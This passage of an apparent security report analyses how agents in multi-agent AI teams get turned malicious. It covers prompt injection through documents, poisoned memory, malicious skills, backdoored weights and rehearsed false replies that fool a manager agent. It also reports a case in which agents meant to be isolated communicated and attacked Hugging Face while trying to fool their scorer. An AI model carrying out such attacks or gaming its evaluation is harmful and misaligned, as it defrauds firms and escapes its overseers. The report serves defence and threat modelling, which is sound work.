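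Sub-agents that do a single task are less exposed. Two other frameworks, Agent Zero and Hermes, create only this type, and start each one with a role prompt instead of the parent's whole memory. A contaminated parent could still copy hostile text into the task, as an orchestrator could when it gives work to any other member. Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to these frameworks having fewer features, not to deliberate security design, so a future version could lose this protection.

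### How a turned agent differs from one hostile from the start

An honest agent that reads documents can follow malicious instructions in an invoice and send the same false message as an agent that a fraudster built. The two may behave quite differently over a longer task.

The fraudster's agent loads its hostile instructions every time it starts, but a turned agent may lose its hostile instructions when the conversation ends, unless it has saved them to memory or passed them to another agent. Many sub-agents exist for only one task, which leaves an attacker little time. But in the Trail of Bits memory demonstration, one page was enough to affect a later task.

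A turned agent may also know more than an outsider's agent. The document reader has a real role in the team, its usual tools and perhaps months of invoices in memory. But the attacker wrote the hostile invoice in advance and may know none of this. A planted text also can't adapt to each reply the way Unit 42's hostile research assistant did, unless the attack opens a way for the attacker to communicate. The attacker can make up for some of this missing knowledge by including instructions for the agent to find out what it needs, as in the ServiceNow test.

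A turned agent still has the system prompt that assigned it honest work, which can make its behaviour inconsistent. In the runs by Triedman and colleagues, some agents warned about the code while helping to run it. In the simulated laboratory, some agents obeyed the instruction without spreading it. In an experiment, writing a harmful goal into an agent's system prompt removes this conflict and probably produces a more determined attacker. Inconsistency won't always reveal a turned agent, though. In the poisoned-document tests by Lupinacci and colleagues, every model that ran the malware also gave the user a correct answer.

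An attacker who turns an agent with planted text has to make that text work on whatever model the firm uses, while the operator of an outside agent can choose a model that follows harmful instructions or use no model at all. In the study by Lupinacci and colleagues, larger models resisted poisoned documents better, but all of them failed at least once when the request came from another agent.

A model's resistance may also weaken with repeated attempts. In a small hierarchy of agents built by Qiao and colleagues, a single request to ignore a confidentiality rule failed in all five trials. When the researchers repeated the request up to 15 times, it succeeded in three of five trials. Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 or 2025, so the attack success rates may not apply to a team of agents running on a current model.

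### Compromised components

Planted text works only if a model follows it, but an attacker with access to one of the system's components may not have to rely on that. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for coding agents, identifies five boundaries where data and authority pass between parties. Four of them separate an agent from its model, its tools, the cloud and the wider software ecosystem. These boundaries also help show what a firm relies on when it runs a team of agents.

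The table lists six components that could turn honest agents malicious. The entries follow from what each component does, and the last column gives a goal the attacker may prefer to misleading other agents.

| Component | Who could change it | Members affected at once | Simpler aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone who can alter the training data or weights, or replace the files the firm downloads | Every member on that model that meets the trigger | Corrupt the model's answers to ordinary users |
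| Model-access intermediary | Its operator, or someone who breaks in | Every member whose model calls pass through it | Read prompts and steal access keys |
| Framework package | Its maintainers, or someone who takes over their publishing account | Every member built with the altered version, in any company | Steal passwords from the computers that install it |
| Shared memory | Anyone whose text a member saves there, or someone with direct write access | Every member that reads the entry | Copy or delete the stored records |
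| Message channel | Someone who controls the link or the software that delivers messages | Members on that link, or the whole team in a broadcast system | Read confidential messages |
| Host machine | An administrator, or an intruder with similar control | Every member on the machine | Use its files and credentials directly |

An attacker can train a model to behave normally until a trigger, such as a certain supplier's name, appears in its input. Lupinacci and colleagues describe two methods, poisoning the training data and changing the weights, which are the numbers that determine how a model responds. They think an outside attacker can't use either method on a commercial model that is accessible only over the internet. They may underestimate the risk to training data, since model makers collect much of it from the public web. A firm that downloads open weights also has to trust whoever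 distributed the files.

The documented evidence on hidden triggers comes from laboratory studies. Peigné and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yang and colleagues of triggers that act only when a model works as an agent, which ordinary chatbot tests might miss. If the invoice team's four in-house agents share one altered model, the agent that checks a payment has the same hidden weakness as the one that reads the invoice. Using different models would reduce this risk, provided that they don't come from the same source. The attacker must still get the trigger to the right agent, as in *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*.

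A model-access intermediary forwards agents' requests to model providers, for example to track costs or switch between models. Its operator may be able to read the complete system prompt, the documents and the model's reply, and a hostile operator could then change any of them in transit. This would let the attacker instruct the whole team without editing a stored prompt, so the change wouldn't appear in the firm's record of prompt changes. This risk is inferred from the intermediary's position, not from a reported attack in which one turned a team of agents. The operator could also copy bank details and access keys without changing anything, which would be easier to do and harder to notice.

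Framework packages contain the code that creates agents and connects them. Trail of Bits notes that Google's framework adds its own text to an agent's context when it uses memory, and supplies the tool that transfers work between agents. An altered version could therefore change what agents read and which other agents they call. Trail of Bits' malicious-tool demonstration is the closest test, but it changed one tool for one agent, not the framework that a whole team runs on.

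An attacker could publish a malicious package using a maintainer's stolen publishing token. The skills in the July 2026 campaign collected such tokens, among other things. Attackers could also exploit coding agents that install software themselves. Jha and colleagues report that models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, so an attacker could register one of those names and upload a malicious package for an agent to install. As with malicious skills, theft would usually be a simpler aim than changing how the agents behave.

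Shared memory is the easiest of the six to reach, because an attacker may need only content access. The ServiceNow case is the best documented example, if a company's ticket records count as shared memory, as they do in practice when several agents read them. The hostile ticket stayed in the system until an administrator's agent opened it. There is also laboratory evidence for attacks through poisoned knowledge bases, including tests by Lupinacci and colleagues, who put the hostile text in the same short passage as useful content to make the agent more likely to retrieve it. In a large document store, a planted passage might go unread for a long time.

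Someone who controls a message channel can change a report after an honest agent has sent it. In the invoice team, an interceptor could replace one account number in the verifier's reply without persuading any model. Encryption makes this difficult for an outsider, so the attacker would probably need to control one end of the link. The best available measurements are of attacks that use hostile text inside messages. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, signing messages and recording their origin reduced successful attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%.

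That improvement is hard to interpret for a turned agent, because the paper doesn't measure the effects of the signature and the record of origin separately. If the document reader accepts a false claim in a hostile invoice, it will sign its false report with its own genuine key. The record of origin may still help, because it could show that the claim came from an outside document.

An attacker has the most direct control through the host machine, where they can edit system prompts, replace tool results or change the logs for every agent that runs there. In the best documented tests, attackers reached the host through a turned agent. Triedman et al. and Lupinacci et al. both began with hostile text and ended with remote control of a computer. Cai et al. had an OpenClaw sub-agent install a disguised program that ran again after a restart, though they instructed the sub-agent themselves and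 had enabled its command-line access.

An intruder with that much control often has no reason to deceive other agents. If the payment system's password is on the machine, the intruder can try to use it directly. Deceiving the other agents makes more sense when a person or another company must approve the payment. A convincing report from the verification agent could then be more useful than a stolen password, because it might persuade the approver to release the money.

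Agents can also cause serious harm without an attacker. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July 2026 test at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, traces the attack to the agents' own efforts to fool the software that scored their work. Vetting suppliers and filtering documents would not address that cause, but limiting what agents can reach could reduce the harm from a misbehaving agent, whether or not an attacker had turned it.

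## Which persona-injection experiments match a plausible threat

Most measurements of what a malicious agent can do to a team come from persona injection. Those results apply to a deployed team only if an attacker could write the same hostile text in the same place, or make one of its agents behave the same way by other means. Some of the best-known experiments include both an attack that matches a real entry point and one that doesn't.

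### Experiments on models from 2023 and 2024

In *Evil Geniuses*, Tian and colleagues (2023) had a group of language-model agents write harmful role descriptions, then added these to the instructions for either a whole team or one agent. In tests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the teams resisted harmful prompts less well than the models did on their own. But the whole-team version requires developer access to rewrite every role, and it leaves no honest agents to mislead. The single-agent version is closer to a real case, such as a downloaded role definition that nobody read.

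In *PsySafe*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took six dimensions of human morality from psychology and wrote a prompt based on the dark side of each. They added instructions that pressed the agent to stay in character and, for harmful requests, worked examples that disguised the purpose. They inserted this text into an agent's system prompt, which requires instruction access, and into the human input, where a user types the task.

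The main results cover the human-input attack alone and the two attacks combined. The combined attacker controls an agent's instructions and also writes the user's request. An employee with edit rights over one agent couldn't normally do both. A smaller test separated the two attacks, using 60 harmless tasks and a team of a planner agent and an assistant agent, which ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo for three rounds.

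| Where the hostile text went | Tasks in which any agent acted harmfully | Both agents did so in round 1 | Both agents did so in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human input only | 100% | 38.3% | 15.0% |
| System prompt only | 100% | 16.6% | 21.6% |
| Both | 100% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

The 100% rates are little help in judging the effect on the team, because they include the injected agent's own output. They show that GPT-3.5 Turbo adopted the persona it was given. The joint rates are more informative, but the system-prompt attack had only a small advantage there, and only in the last round, when it corrupted both agents in 13 tasks and the human-input attack did so in nine. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the system-prompt attack penetrates teams better and significantly raises the joint rate, but their figures for harmless tasks in the first two rounds show the opposite. The team had two members,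 so at least half of it was hostile in the system-prompt attack.

In MetaGPT, a framework that imitates a software company, human input alone led to harmful behaviour in 2.6% of 200 harmless tasks. Adding the hostile system prompt raised this to 57%, although all the tested agents acted harmfully together in 2.1% of tasks. The same combination in the planner-and-assistant team produced harmful behaviour in every task, and its agents acted harmfully together in 51% of first rounds. The MetaGPT test covered only three of the framework's five agents and a single round, so team layout may not explain the whole gap.

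The human-input attack doesn't model a hostile member well, because a user who types the hostile text is usually misusing their own team. The harmful tasks in PsySafe have the same problem, since they measure whether a team will help a user who wants something dangerous. Another variant reinserted the hostile text after every agent's turn, which raised the joint rate in round three from 15% to 53.3% on harmless tasks. An ordinary user couldn't do this without controlling the software that carries the messages.

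PsySafe's results also depended on the dark character itself. Removing it and keeping the rest of the prompt cut harmful behaviour on harmless tasks from 100% to 3.3%. A popular jailbreak prompt, written to make a model ignore its safety training, caused none. Even in 2023, models differed in how far the harm spread. With GPT-4 Turbo, at least one agent acted harmfully in 83.3% of the harmless tasks, but the two agents never did so in the same round. With Vicuna-13b, a small open model, both agents acted harmfully in more than three-quarters of the tasks in each round. These percentages are not a reliable way to predict how a team of agents on a 2026 model would behave.

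Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made the bad agent look ordinary. One method rewrote an agent's profile so that it kept its job but quietly introduced mistakes. The other left the agent unchanged and inserted errors directly into its messages. Teams in which one agent supervised two others, which could also talk to each other, lost the least performance.

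The altered profile is a good model of a dishonest employee with edit rights, who would want the agent to look normal. The advantage of the altered messages is that the result doesn't depend on whether a model agrees to play a villain. But the errors in those messages are random, while a fraudster who attacks the invoice team needs a specific one, the approval of a certain bank account. Random errors can't show how often that mistake would get through.

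### Compromised agents in TAMAS

Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) defined their attacker's position more clearly in *TAMAS*. The attacker knows each agent's role and tools but nothing about the models' internals, which is roughly what an employee could learn by using the system. They built four-agent teams for education, finance, healthcare, law and news, and ran them on ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-32B.

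Three of their six attacks edit system prompts. If agent $j$ has the system prompt $p_j$, the attacker replaces it with

$$p_j + \delta_j,$$

where $\delta_j$ is the hostile addition, and leaves the honest agents' prompts unchanged. In the "Byzantine" attack, a term from research on unreliable computer networks, one agent returns false results, nonsense or nothing. In the colluding attack, two agents work towards a shared harmful goal. In the contradicting attack, two agents with similar jobs give conflicting answers to derail the task.

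With Microsoft's Magentic-One orchestrator, the Byzantine attack succeeded an average of 44% of the time in the published scores, compared with 10% for contradicting agents and 4% for colluding agents. A hostile instruction added to the user's request succeeded 82% of the time, and one planted in a tool's output 27%.

These averages can't rank the attacks by danger, because success is defined differently for each attack. A Byzantine agent succeeds if the task fails, so it can succeed by doing no work. The colluding attack succeeds only if both hostile agents call a harmful tool that the researchers added. Under Magentic-One, at least one of them did so in only 12% to 30% of cases, depending on the model. The team's responses included no outright refusals in this test, so safety training doesn't obviously explain why the agents usually didn't call the tool. They may have misunderstood their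 instructions, or the orchestrator may not have given them a suitable turn.

The attack also relies on added tools, which limits who could carry it out. In the news team, for example, one agent received a tool that promotes emotionally manipulative articles. Someone who builds an agent in a workplace product may be able to attach such a tool, but someone who can edit only the agent's instructions can't. An outside provider could give its own agent any tool, but that tool would not reach the firm's internal systems unless the firm connected it.

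In an appendix, TAMAS reports a test of a hostile agent that did nothing harmful itself and only tried to persuade the other agents. It failed in every domain, with every model and in every team layout. In tests by Lupinacci and colleagues, every model obeyed another agent's harmful request at least once, but the receiving agent's job was to carry out requests. An outside agent with no access to the firm's tools can often only talk, so its success may depend on whether the agent it talks to has instructions to obey.

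The individual scores in TAMAS are imprecise. Each combination of attack, model and layout had 50 cases, so GPT-4's Byzantine score of 34% has a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 48%. A language model judged the less clear-cut outcomes, which adds another source of error. In a check against human labels on 140 logs, it scored 80% for Byzantine agents and 75% for contradicting agents, on a measure that combines false alarms and misses.

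### A stronger attacker and newer models

Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, describe three ways an attacker might gain control of an agent. A third party may have supplied the agent, one of several organisations that run the team's agents may be malicious, or someone may have broken into an honest agent's computer. The experiment treats the agents the same in all three cases. The attacker can make them send any answer and can coordinate several of them.

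Each team has a manager and four groups of ten agents. The manager gives a subtask to one group, whose members answer it separately. The manager then combines the ten answers by a fixed rule. Two agents in one group are hostile. The agents run on a mix of models current in 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen-3.8-27B, and work on 500 tasks in the same five fields as TAMAS.

The hostile agents don't receive a wicked character. Their owner rehearses each reply on a private copy of the team:

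1. A language model drafts four versions of the false answers.
2. A copy of the manager combines each version with honest answers and produces a result.
3. Another model scores the results and explains why each draft worked or failed.
4. The attacker keeps the two best drafts and has the first model write four variations of each.

The process runs for 15 rounds and produces 116 candidate drafts for a single subtask. An outside provider could do this on its own servers if the firm tolerates a slow reply. A supplier who plants text in an invoice couldn't, because the text must be final before the team reads it.

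Wang and colleagues vary what the attacker knows. In the strongest case, it sees the honest agents' answers before replying and knows both the manager's model and the rule for combining answers. They acknowledge that attackers may rarely have this knowledge in practice, since getting it might require controlling the links between the agents and the manager. They include the case to estimate an upper bound on the threat, and the attack's success rate reached 100% in some settings. That figure is useful for testing a defence, which should hold even against an attacker who knows this much, but it is a poor forecast of what the supplier-verification company could do.

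The next table shows the value of each kind of knowledge under one combining rule, DecentLLMs, in which several models score every answer and the manager takes the highest-scoring one. The percentages are averages over the five fields.

| What the attacker knows besides its own agents | Final answer was wrong | Final answer was the one the attacker chose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 46% |
| The manager's model and the honest agents' answers | 52% | 50% |
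| The manager's model and the combining rule | 87% | 78% |
| All three | 92% | 83% |

Under this rule, seeing the other agents' answers hardly helped, but knowing how the manager would choose between them helped a great deal. An attacker might learn the rule from the developer's documentation without breaking into anything.

Even the attacker in the first row has some unrealistic advantages. It rehearses with models and combining rules from the same short lists as the real team's, so its guesses are often right. When the goal is to make the team give any wrong answer, it scores its drafts against the correct one, which a real attacker might not have. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the tasks, the reference answers and the attacks, and then judged whether the attacks had worked. Claude Opus 5 checked the reference answers, but the judge could still miss the same things as the attacker. An outsider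 would probably succeed less than 50% of the time against a team built this way.

The invoice team, by contrast, has one agent in each role. When Wang and colleagues reduced every group to one agent and made that agent hostile, the attack succeeded every time, because the manager used its answer directly. The experiment with ten agents may therefore understate the danger to simpler teams. But the one-agent test shows only that a manager who checks nothing will pass on a lie. It didn't cover a team in which another member, such as the payment checker, can compare the answer with separate records.

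The researchers' own defence relies on having several agents in each role. For a group of $m$ agents with at most $f$ hostile members, software converts each answer into a list of numbers, $e_k$, that represents its meaning. It then finds the $m - f - 2$ other answers closest to it, $N_k$, and gives the answer the score

$$S_k = \sum_{l \in N_k} \cos(e_k, e_l).$$

The manager uses the answer with the highest score. With ten agents and $f = 2$, each answer's score comes from its six nearest neighbours, so two hostile agents can't win by agreeing with each other. This scoring method cut the success of every attack to nearly zero. It became vulnerable when the developers set $f$ to one but two agents were hostile, and it can't work with a single agent.

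The same experiment also tested TAMAS-style hostile system prompts, so it shows how persona injection performs on newer models. With no extra knowledge and DecentLLMs as the rule, the hostile prompts led to a wrong final answer in 8% of tasks, compared with 50% for the rehearsed replies. Under a different rule, which removes suspected prompt injections and summarises the rest, the figures were 17% and 47%. In the decentralised team that Laws and colleagues tested, honest agents on gpt-6.1-sol also recovered from more than half of the false intermediate results. Newer teams can often withstand crude sabotage but remain vulnerable to an attacker who prepares well or supplies the final answer.

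### Matching each experiment to an entry point

The table rates how closely each setup matches a plausible threat. "Close match" means a real attacker could hold the same position with few changes to the experiment.

| Setup | Where the hostile text went | Who could put it there | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evil Geniuses*, whole team | Every member's role description | The team's developer | No clear match |
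| *Evil Geniuses*, one agent | One role description | An employee with edit rights, or the author of a shared role file | Match with changes |
| Zhang and colleagues, system prompt | An agent's system prompt | The same people | Match with changes |
| Zhang and colleagues, human input | The user's request | The user | No clear match |
| Zhang and colleagues, both | System prompt and request | A user who can also edit the agent | No clear match |
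| Huang and colleagues, altered profile | One agent's profile | An employee with edit rights | Close match |
| Huang and colleagues, altered messages | Messages an agent has already written | Someone who controls the channel or the host | Match with changes |
| Kavathekar and colleagues, Byzantine agent | One system prompt, with added tools | An employee who builds the agent, or an outside provider | Match with changes |
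| Kavathekar and colleagues, colluding or contradicting agents | Two system prompts | Someone who can edit both agents, or a company that supplies both | Match with changes |
| Wang and colleagues, no extra knowledge | The replies of two hostile agents | An outside provider | Close match |
| Wang and colleagues, full knowledge | The replies of two hostile agents | A provider who can also read the team's internal messages | No clear match |

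The changes needed to match a plausible threat are mostly small. A hostile role file or system prompt needs a specific, profitable goal rather than a general wish to do harm. The Byzantine agent's false answers need to benefit someone, and the errors in altered messages need to be chosen rather than random. Colluding agents need a reason to be on the same team, which might be easy for a company that supplies several agents to arrange but much harder for two unconnected attackers.

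The "close match" verdict for the attacker with no extra knowledge applies to teams that ask several agents the same question. A firm with one outside agent in each role should use the setup with one agent per group.

PsySafe's human-input attack tests what happens when users type hostile text, which is a real concern for a company that offers a team of agents to the public. The results are evidence about misuse, but the attack doesn't clearly match the threat of a hostile agent on the team.

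### Why a hostile prompt can stand in for other attacks

Researchers can reasonably use persona injection even though few outsiders can edit a system prompt, because the other agents see only the hostile agent's messages, not its prompt. If the supplier-verification agent approves a fraudster's bank account, the orchestrator receives the same message whether the agent's owner ordered the lie, an intruder changed its prompt or an interceptor altered its reply. To produce that message, researchers can therefore use whichever method is easiest.

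The argument is easier to test when written as a formula. Let $m$ stand for the full set of messages that a hostile member sends during a task, and suppose that its position in the team and its permissions stay fixed. As before, $A$ means that the attacker has obtained access and $S$ that the attack succeeds. Then

$$P(S \mid A, \text{route}) = \sum_m P(m \mid \text{route}) \, P(S \mid m).$$

The last factor, the honest agents' reaction to a given set of messages, shouldn't depend on the route as long as the route leaves no visible trace, and a persona experiment can measure it fairly. The first factor is the chance that a given route produces those messages, so a hostile prompt can fully stand in for the real attack only if it produces roughly the same messages.

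Some evidence suggests that how a lie is produced makes little difference by itself. Wang and colleagues compared the hostile system prompts with two attacks in which a language model simply wrote the false answers, without a hostile role. With DecentLLMs and no extra knowledge, the three attacks caused a wrong final answer in 8%, 8% and 10% of tasks. Rehearsing the lie raised the success rate to 50%.

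Persona experiments can also compare two team designs fairly even if nobody knows how likely an attack is. Suppose that the hostile member succeeds 40% of the time in a team without a payment checker and 10% of the time in a team with one. If an attacker is equally likely to get into either team, the unknown probability cancels out:

$$\frac{P(A) \times 0.4}{P(A) \times 0.1} = 4.$$

The first design is four times as risky, whatever the value of $P(A)$. This holds unless the design affects who gets in, for example if one team took agents from an open registry and the other from a fixed list.

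### Where the substitution breaks down

An openly malicious persona may be easier to notice than a real attacker. PsySafe's most successful defence gave each agent a twelve-item test for dark personality traits and had another agent rewrite the prompts of those with worrying scores. This reduced the share of harmless tasks with any harmful behaviour from 100% to 21.6%, and the two agents never acted harmfully together. But a verification agent that answers honestly except about one bank account would probably pass a personality test. Other agents that react to an openly malicious tone might also accept a polite lie, so the experiment could understate the danger of a subtle attacker.

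The objection also affects how likely the attack is if somebody reviews the prompt before the agent joins. A maintainer who reads an order to be cruel will probably reject the agent, but an automated filter may let it through. When Zhang and colleagues checked the human input for hostile text, the safety filter Llama Guard flagged it in only 1.6% of harmless tasks, and GPT-4 in 16.7%. Nobody reviews an outside provider's prompt, so its wording matters only through the messages it produces. The few real skills that rewrote an agent's identity gave it a new mission and loyalty, which might look less alarming than a villainous persona.

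A second weakness of persona experiments is that the model may refuse or forget its malicious role, while an outside attacker can use a model without safety training, or no model at all. The experiment may count these lapses as failed attacks, and so understate what an outsider could do and how much harm they could cause.

But safety training may be the smaller part of that gap. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, an ordinary commercial model, wrote the successful false answers. The attacker's main advantage was the chance to rehearse, which experimenters could give a hostile member without finding an unrestricted model.

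Persona injection probably overstates the threat from an honest agent hijacked by a document, such as a poisoned invoice, because that agent serves its attacker less consistently than one given a malicious persona. The same result can understate the threat from a dishonest provider.

Persona experiments also skip admission, since the hostile member is in place before the first task. Admission usually affects only how likely harm is, but it can also change how the attacker behaves. If the firm gives new agents a month of trial work, the hostile verifier must do good work for that month. An experiment in which it lies from the first task leaves out the trust it would have gained during the trial.

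The last objection is that anyone who can write a system prompt may have easier ways to cause harm. The invoice team's administrator could change the payment software directly, and would have little reason to persuade a payment checker through its prompt. The clerk who offers a helper agent has no such alternative, so a hostile prompt may be the clerk's best option. The objection affects how likely an attacker is to use a hostile prompt and how much a firm gains by protecting prompts, but not what such a prompt does to a team. If the administrator can switch to another method, better protection for the prompts will barely reduce the firm's total risk.

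### What a deployment-relevant experiment needs

To apply to a real team, an experiment should start with a particular attacker and grant only the access that attacker would have. For the invoice team, researchers could test the verification company and the clerk separately. The company's agent would run outside the team, on any model or program, and receive only the requests the orchestrator sends it. The company could test the agent's replies in advance but couldn't read the other agents' prompts. The clerk could edit only one helper's instructions, and a maintainer would read the first version before adding the helper.

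The attacker also needs a profitable goal. In this team, that might be to queue a payment to a chosen account and get it past the person who reviews it. Counting every wrong answer would mix profitable fraud with accidents that help nobody. The orchestrator should decide when to call the hostile agent, as it does in normal work, and the researchers should report how often it does so.

For a good comparison, researchers could run the team with a working verifier, with an honest but unreliable one that makes random mistakes, and with a hostile one that gives false answers equally often. If the hostile verifier gets more false payments through than the unreliable one, its choice of lies matters. If the two do equal damage, the firm's problem is that nobody checks the verifier's answers, and it would have that problem even with no attackers. The Byzantine test in TAMAS can't distinguish between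 these explanations.

Researchers should test the agent team with current models and the permissions it has in production, including any human approval, and repeat the test when either changes. They also need many more runs than most of these studies had. A standard test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 5% and a 10% success rate needs about 430 runs of each version, whereas TAMAS had 50 for each combination.

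Researchers need to test separately whether a firm would admit a hostile agent. With the firm's permission, they could submit a harmless stand-in through the normal process and see whether staff approve it. They could then change its instructions and record whether anyone notices. A few trials wouldn't give a precise probability of entry, but they would provide some evidence about the firm's checks, so researchers wouldn't have to assume that the agent always gets in.

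## Assessing one deployment and choosing its controls

A firm can judge much of its exposure before it runs any experiments, because most of the facts it needs are in contracts, permission settings and configuration files. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies OWASP's general list of agent threats to multi-agent systems, and NIST, the US standards agency, is preparing security controls for AI, with multi-agent systems as one proposed use case. The procedure below is narrower, covering only how an attacker could gain control of a member of one particular team and what that member could then do.

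### The procedure

1. List every member and component. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, a published method for agent systems, has a similar inventory in its second phase, covering models, data stores, tools and APIs. Installed skills, shared memory, temporary sub-agents and agents whose owners have left the firm belong on the list too.
2. Record who can write to each entry, replace it or admit it. Include indirect access, such as that of the employee who manages a group with editing rights.
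3. List what each member can read and do, counting only the limits that software enforces.
4. Trace which colleagues act on each member's output without a check. A check counts only if it uses information that the sender can't change.
5. Grade the evidence for each route, from "observed in real attacks" down to "only assumed", and note what access the attacker had in each test.
6. Choose controls, starting with routes that end in an action nobody can reverse.
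7. Repeat the assessment after any change to the members, models, permissions or skills, or to the ownership of a supplier.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an imaginary organisation that skipped several of these steps. The organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over one of the procurement agent's minor tools and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. These actions are logged as those of a trusted agent, so nobody notices for some time.

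To find this problem, the organisation needed to know what the procurement agent could do and who acted on its messages, because an inventory alone would have shown only legitimate agents. Tracing this will probably take longer than any other step, because someone has to work out, for each kind of message, what the recipient would do if it were false.

### The invoice team without outsiders

In the closed version of the invoice team, the firm runs only its four in-house agents on a commercial model. The payment checker compares bank accounts with a register that finance staff maintain. An employee releases the payment queue each afternoon, and a script then converts the approved payments into the bank's format. Two other employees can edit all four system prompts.

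| Member | Who else could change its behaviour | What it can do | Where its output goes unchecked | Best evidence for that route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Anyone whose text reaches it in a report | Assign work to the other three | Each agent accepts its tasks | Shown in a laboratory |
| Document reader | Anyone who can email an invoice | Read the mailbox and report | The orchestrator accepts its status reports | Shown on a shipped product |
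| Payment checker | Anyone whose text reaches it in a report | Queue payments | A hurried employee may release the queue unread | Shown in a laboratory |
| Coding agent | The authors of any library in the project | Edit and run scripts | Nobody checks the bank file after conversion | Shown on a shipped product |

The document reader is the easiest agent to attack, but the damage it can do is limited. If a planted instruction makes it report a fraudster's bank account, the payment checker will find that the account doesn't match the register. This protection disappears if any agent can update the register, since a false message about a supplier changing banks could then lead that agent to alter the record the checker uses. The firm should let only finance staff change the register, after they phone the supplier on a number already on file.

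The coding agent is harder to reach and more dangerous. Its script runs after the payment checker and the employee have finished, so a hijacked coding agent could replace an account number and nobody would check it again. The firm might easily have missed this, because the coding agent has no access to the payment queue and its job description doesn't mention payments. A short program that the coding agent can't edit could compare the bank file with the approved queue and stop the transfer if they differ.

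The two employees who edit the prompts could make any of the agents malicious, and so could an intruder on the host machine. An altered model would affect all four agents. These routes remain even in a closed team, and adding a second payment-checking agent on the same model and machine would do little to block them.

### Adding a community skill and an outside verifier

To save time, the firm now installs a community skill that helps the coding agent convert spreadsheets, and it replaces the staff register with the outside supplier-verification agent.

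The people who could change the coding agent's behaviour now also include the skill's author, anyone who takes over the author's account and whoever controls a web address from which the skill fetches content. The evidence for this route is also stronger, because real attackers have published malicious skills, though most of the known ones steal data and don't try to mislead other agents. Confirmed malicious skills make up well under 1% of the large indexes, but the firm's risk depends more on how it picks a skill and what the coding agent can read. If the payment system's password is on the same machine, an attacker could steal it through the skill without needing the other agents.

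The verifier's entry has gaps because the firm doesn't know which model the verification company uses, who edits its agent's prompt or which suppliers it depends on. The assessor should write "unknown" in each gap, because a reader could take a blank to mean that nobody has access. The firm can fill some of the gaps through its contract, for example by requiring the company to report changes of model or ownership.

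The verifier has fewer permissions than any other member, but the payment checker accepts its confirmation without checking it, so a false confirmation can send money to a fraudster. The evidence for a hostile outside agent comes from security companies' test setups, so the grade is "shown in a laboratory".

Removing the register did more harm than adding the verifier. A fraudster who controls the verifier can now send an invoice with a false account number and confirm it. The firm could restore the register and let the verifier block a payment but not approve a new account by itself. A hostile verifier could still delay payments, but it would also need to fool the finance staff to divert one. This requires one phone call for each new account rather than one for each invoice.

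### Estimating the risk of one route

The risk of admitting a fraudulent verification service is a product of four probabilities:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{offered}) \times P(\text{admitted} \mid \text{offered}) \times P(\text{believed} \mid \text{admitted}) \times P(\text{not stopped} \mid \text{believed}).$$

"Offered" means a hostile service is among the candidates the firm considers in a given year. "Believed" means the team accepts a false answer from it, and "not stopped" means the money then leaves. Each step happens only if the one before it has, so each probability applies only to cases that reached that step.

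This condition affects which numbers belong in the formula. If the firm accepts one candidate in five, a fraudster's chance of being accepted may differ from 20%, because a fraudster prepares for the vetting. Similarly, the last factor covers only lies that have already convinced the team, and a reviewer who catches most clumsy errors may catch few of those.

All the inputs in the next table are invented. With the middle values, the yearly risk is $0.05 \times 0.10 \times 0.80 \times 0.25 = 0.001$, or one in 1,000. The last column shows the yearly risk when only that row's input moves between its low and high values.

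| Step | Low | Middle | High | Yearly risk when only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offered | 1% | 5% | 20% | 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 250 |
| Admitted | 2% | 10% | 30% | 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 333 |
| Believed | 50% | 80% | 95% | 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 842 |
| Not stopped | 5% | 25% | 60% | 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 417 |

The risk is one in 200,000 if every input takes its low value and about one in 29 if every input takes its high value. The firm can't estimate its expected loss from a range that wide, and quoting only the middle result would hide how uncertain the inputs are.

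The formula is more useful for comparing controls. If phoning suppliers reduces the last factor from 25% to 5%, the route's risk falls to a fifth, whatever the other three values are. Attack experiments mostly measure whether a team believes a lie, but with the table's inputs that factor changes the result least, because it is already high. A firm would probably learn more by testing its own admission process and payment controls.

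Multiplying probabilities gives the wrong result when one cause can open two routes or defeat two checks. Suppose a payment needs approval from two agents, and an attacker has a 5% chance of turning each one malicious in a year. If the two events were independent, the chance of both would be 0.25%. If the attacker would use the same stolen administrator password to turn both, the chance is 5%, which is twenty times higher. Two agents that run on the same model or read the same false report have a similar weakness. The assessor should list these shared causes first and estimate the chance of each directly.

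### What an alarm from a card checker means

A firm that lets its orchestrator find outside agents could check their Agent Cards before admitting them. SECCARD, a checker built by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, first tests whether a card follows the A2A format. It then applies fixed rules, such as a check for hidden characters, and gives the text to a language model with no tools or memory. The model labels the card benign, suspicious or malicious.

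To test the judges, the researchers took 60 benign cards from their scan of public domains and made ten altered versions of each, one for each kind of manipulation. The best judge, GPT-5.5, detected 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and raised a false alarm on 1.7% of the originals.

Suppose that a firm checks 200 cards, two of them hostile. At these rates the judge would catch about 1.9 of the hostile cards and flag 3.4 honest ones. The share of alarms that are right is

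$$\frac{0.97 \times 2}{0.97 \times 2 + 0.017 \times 198} \approx 37\%.$$

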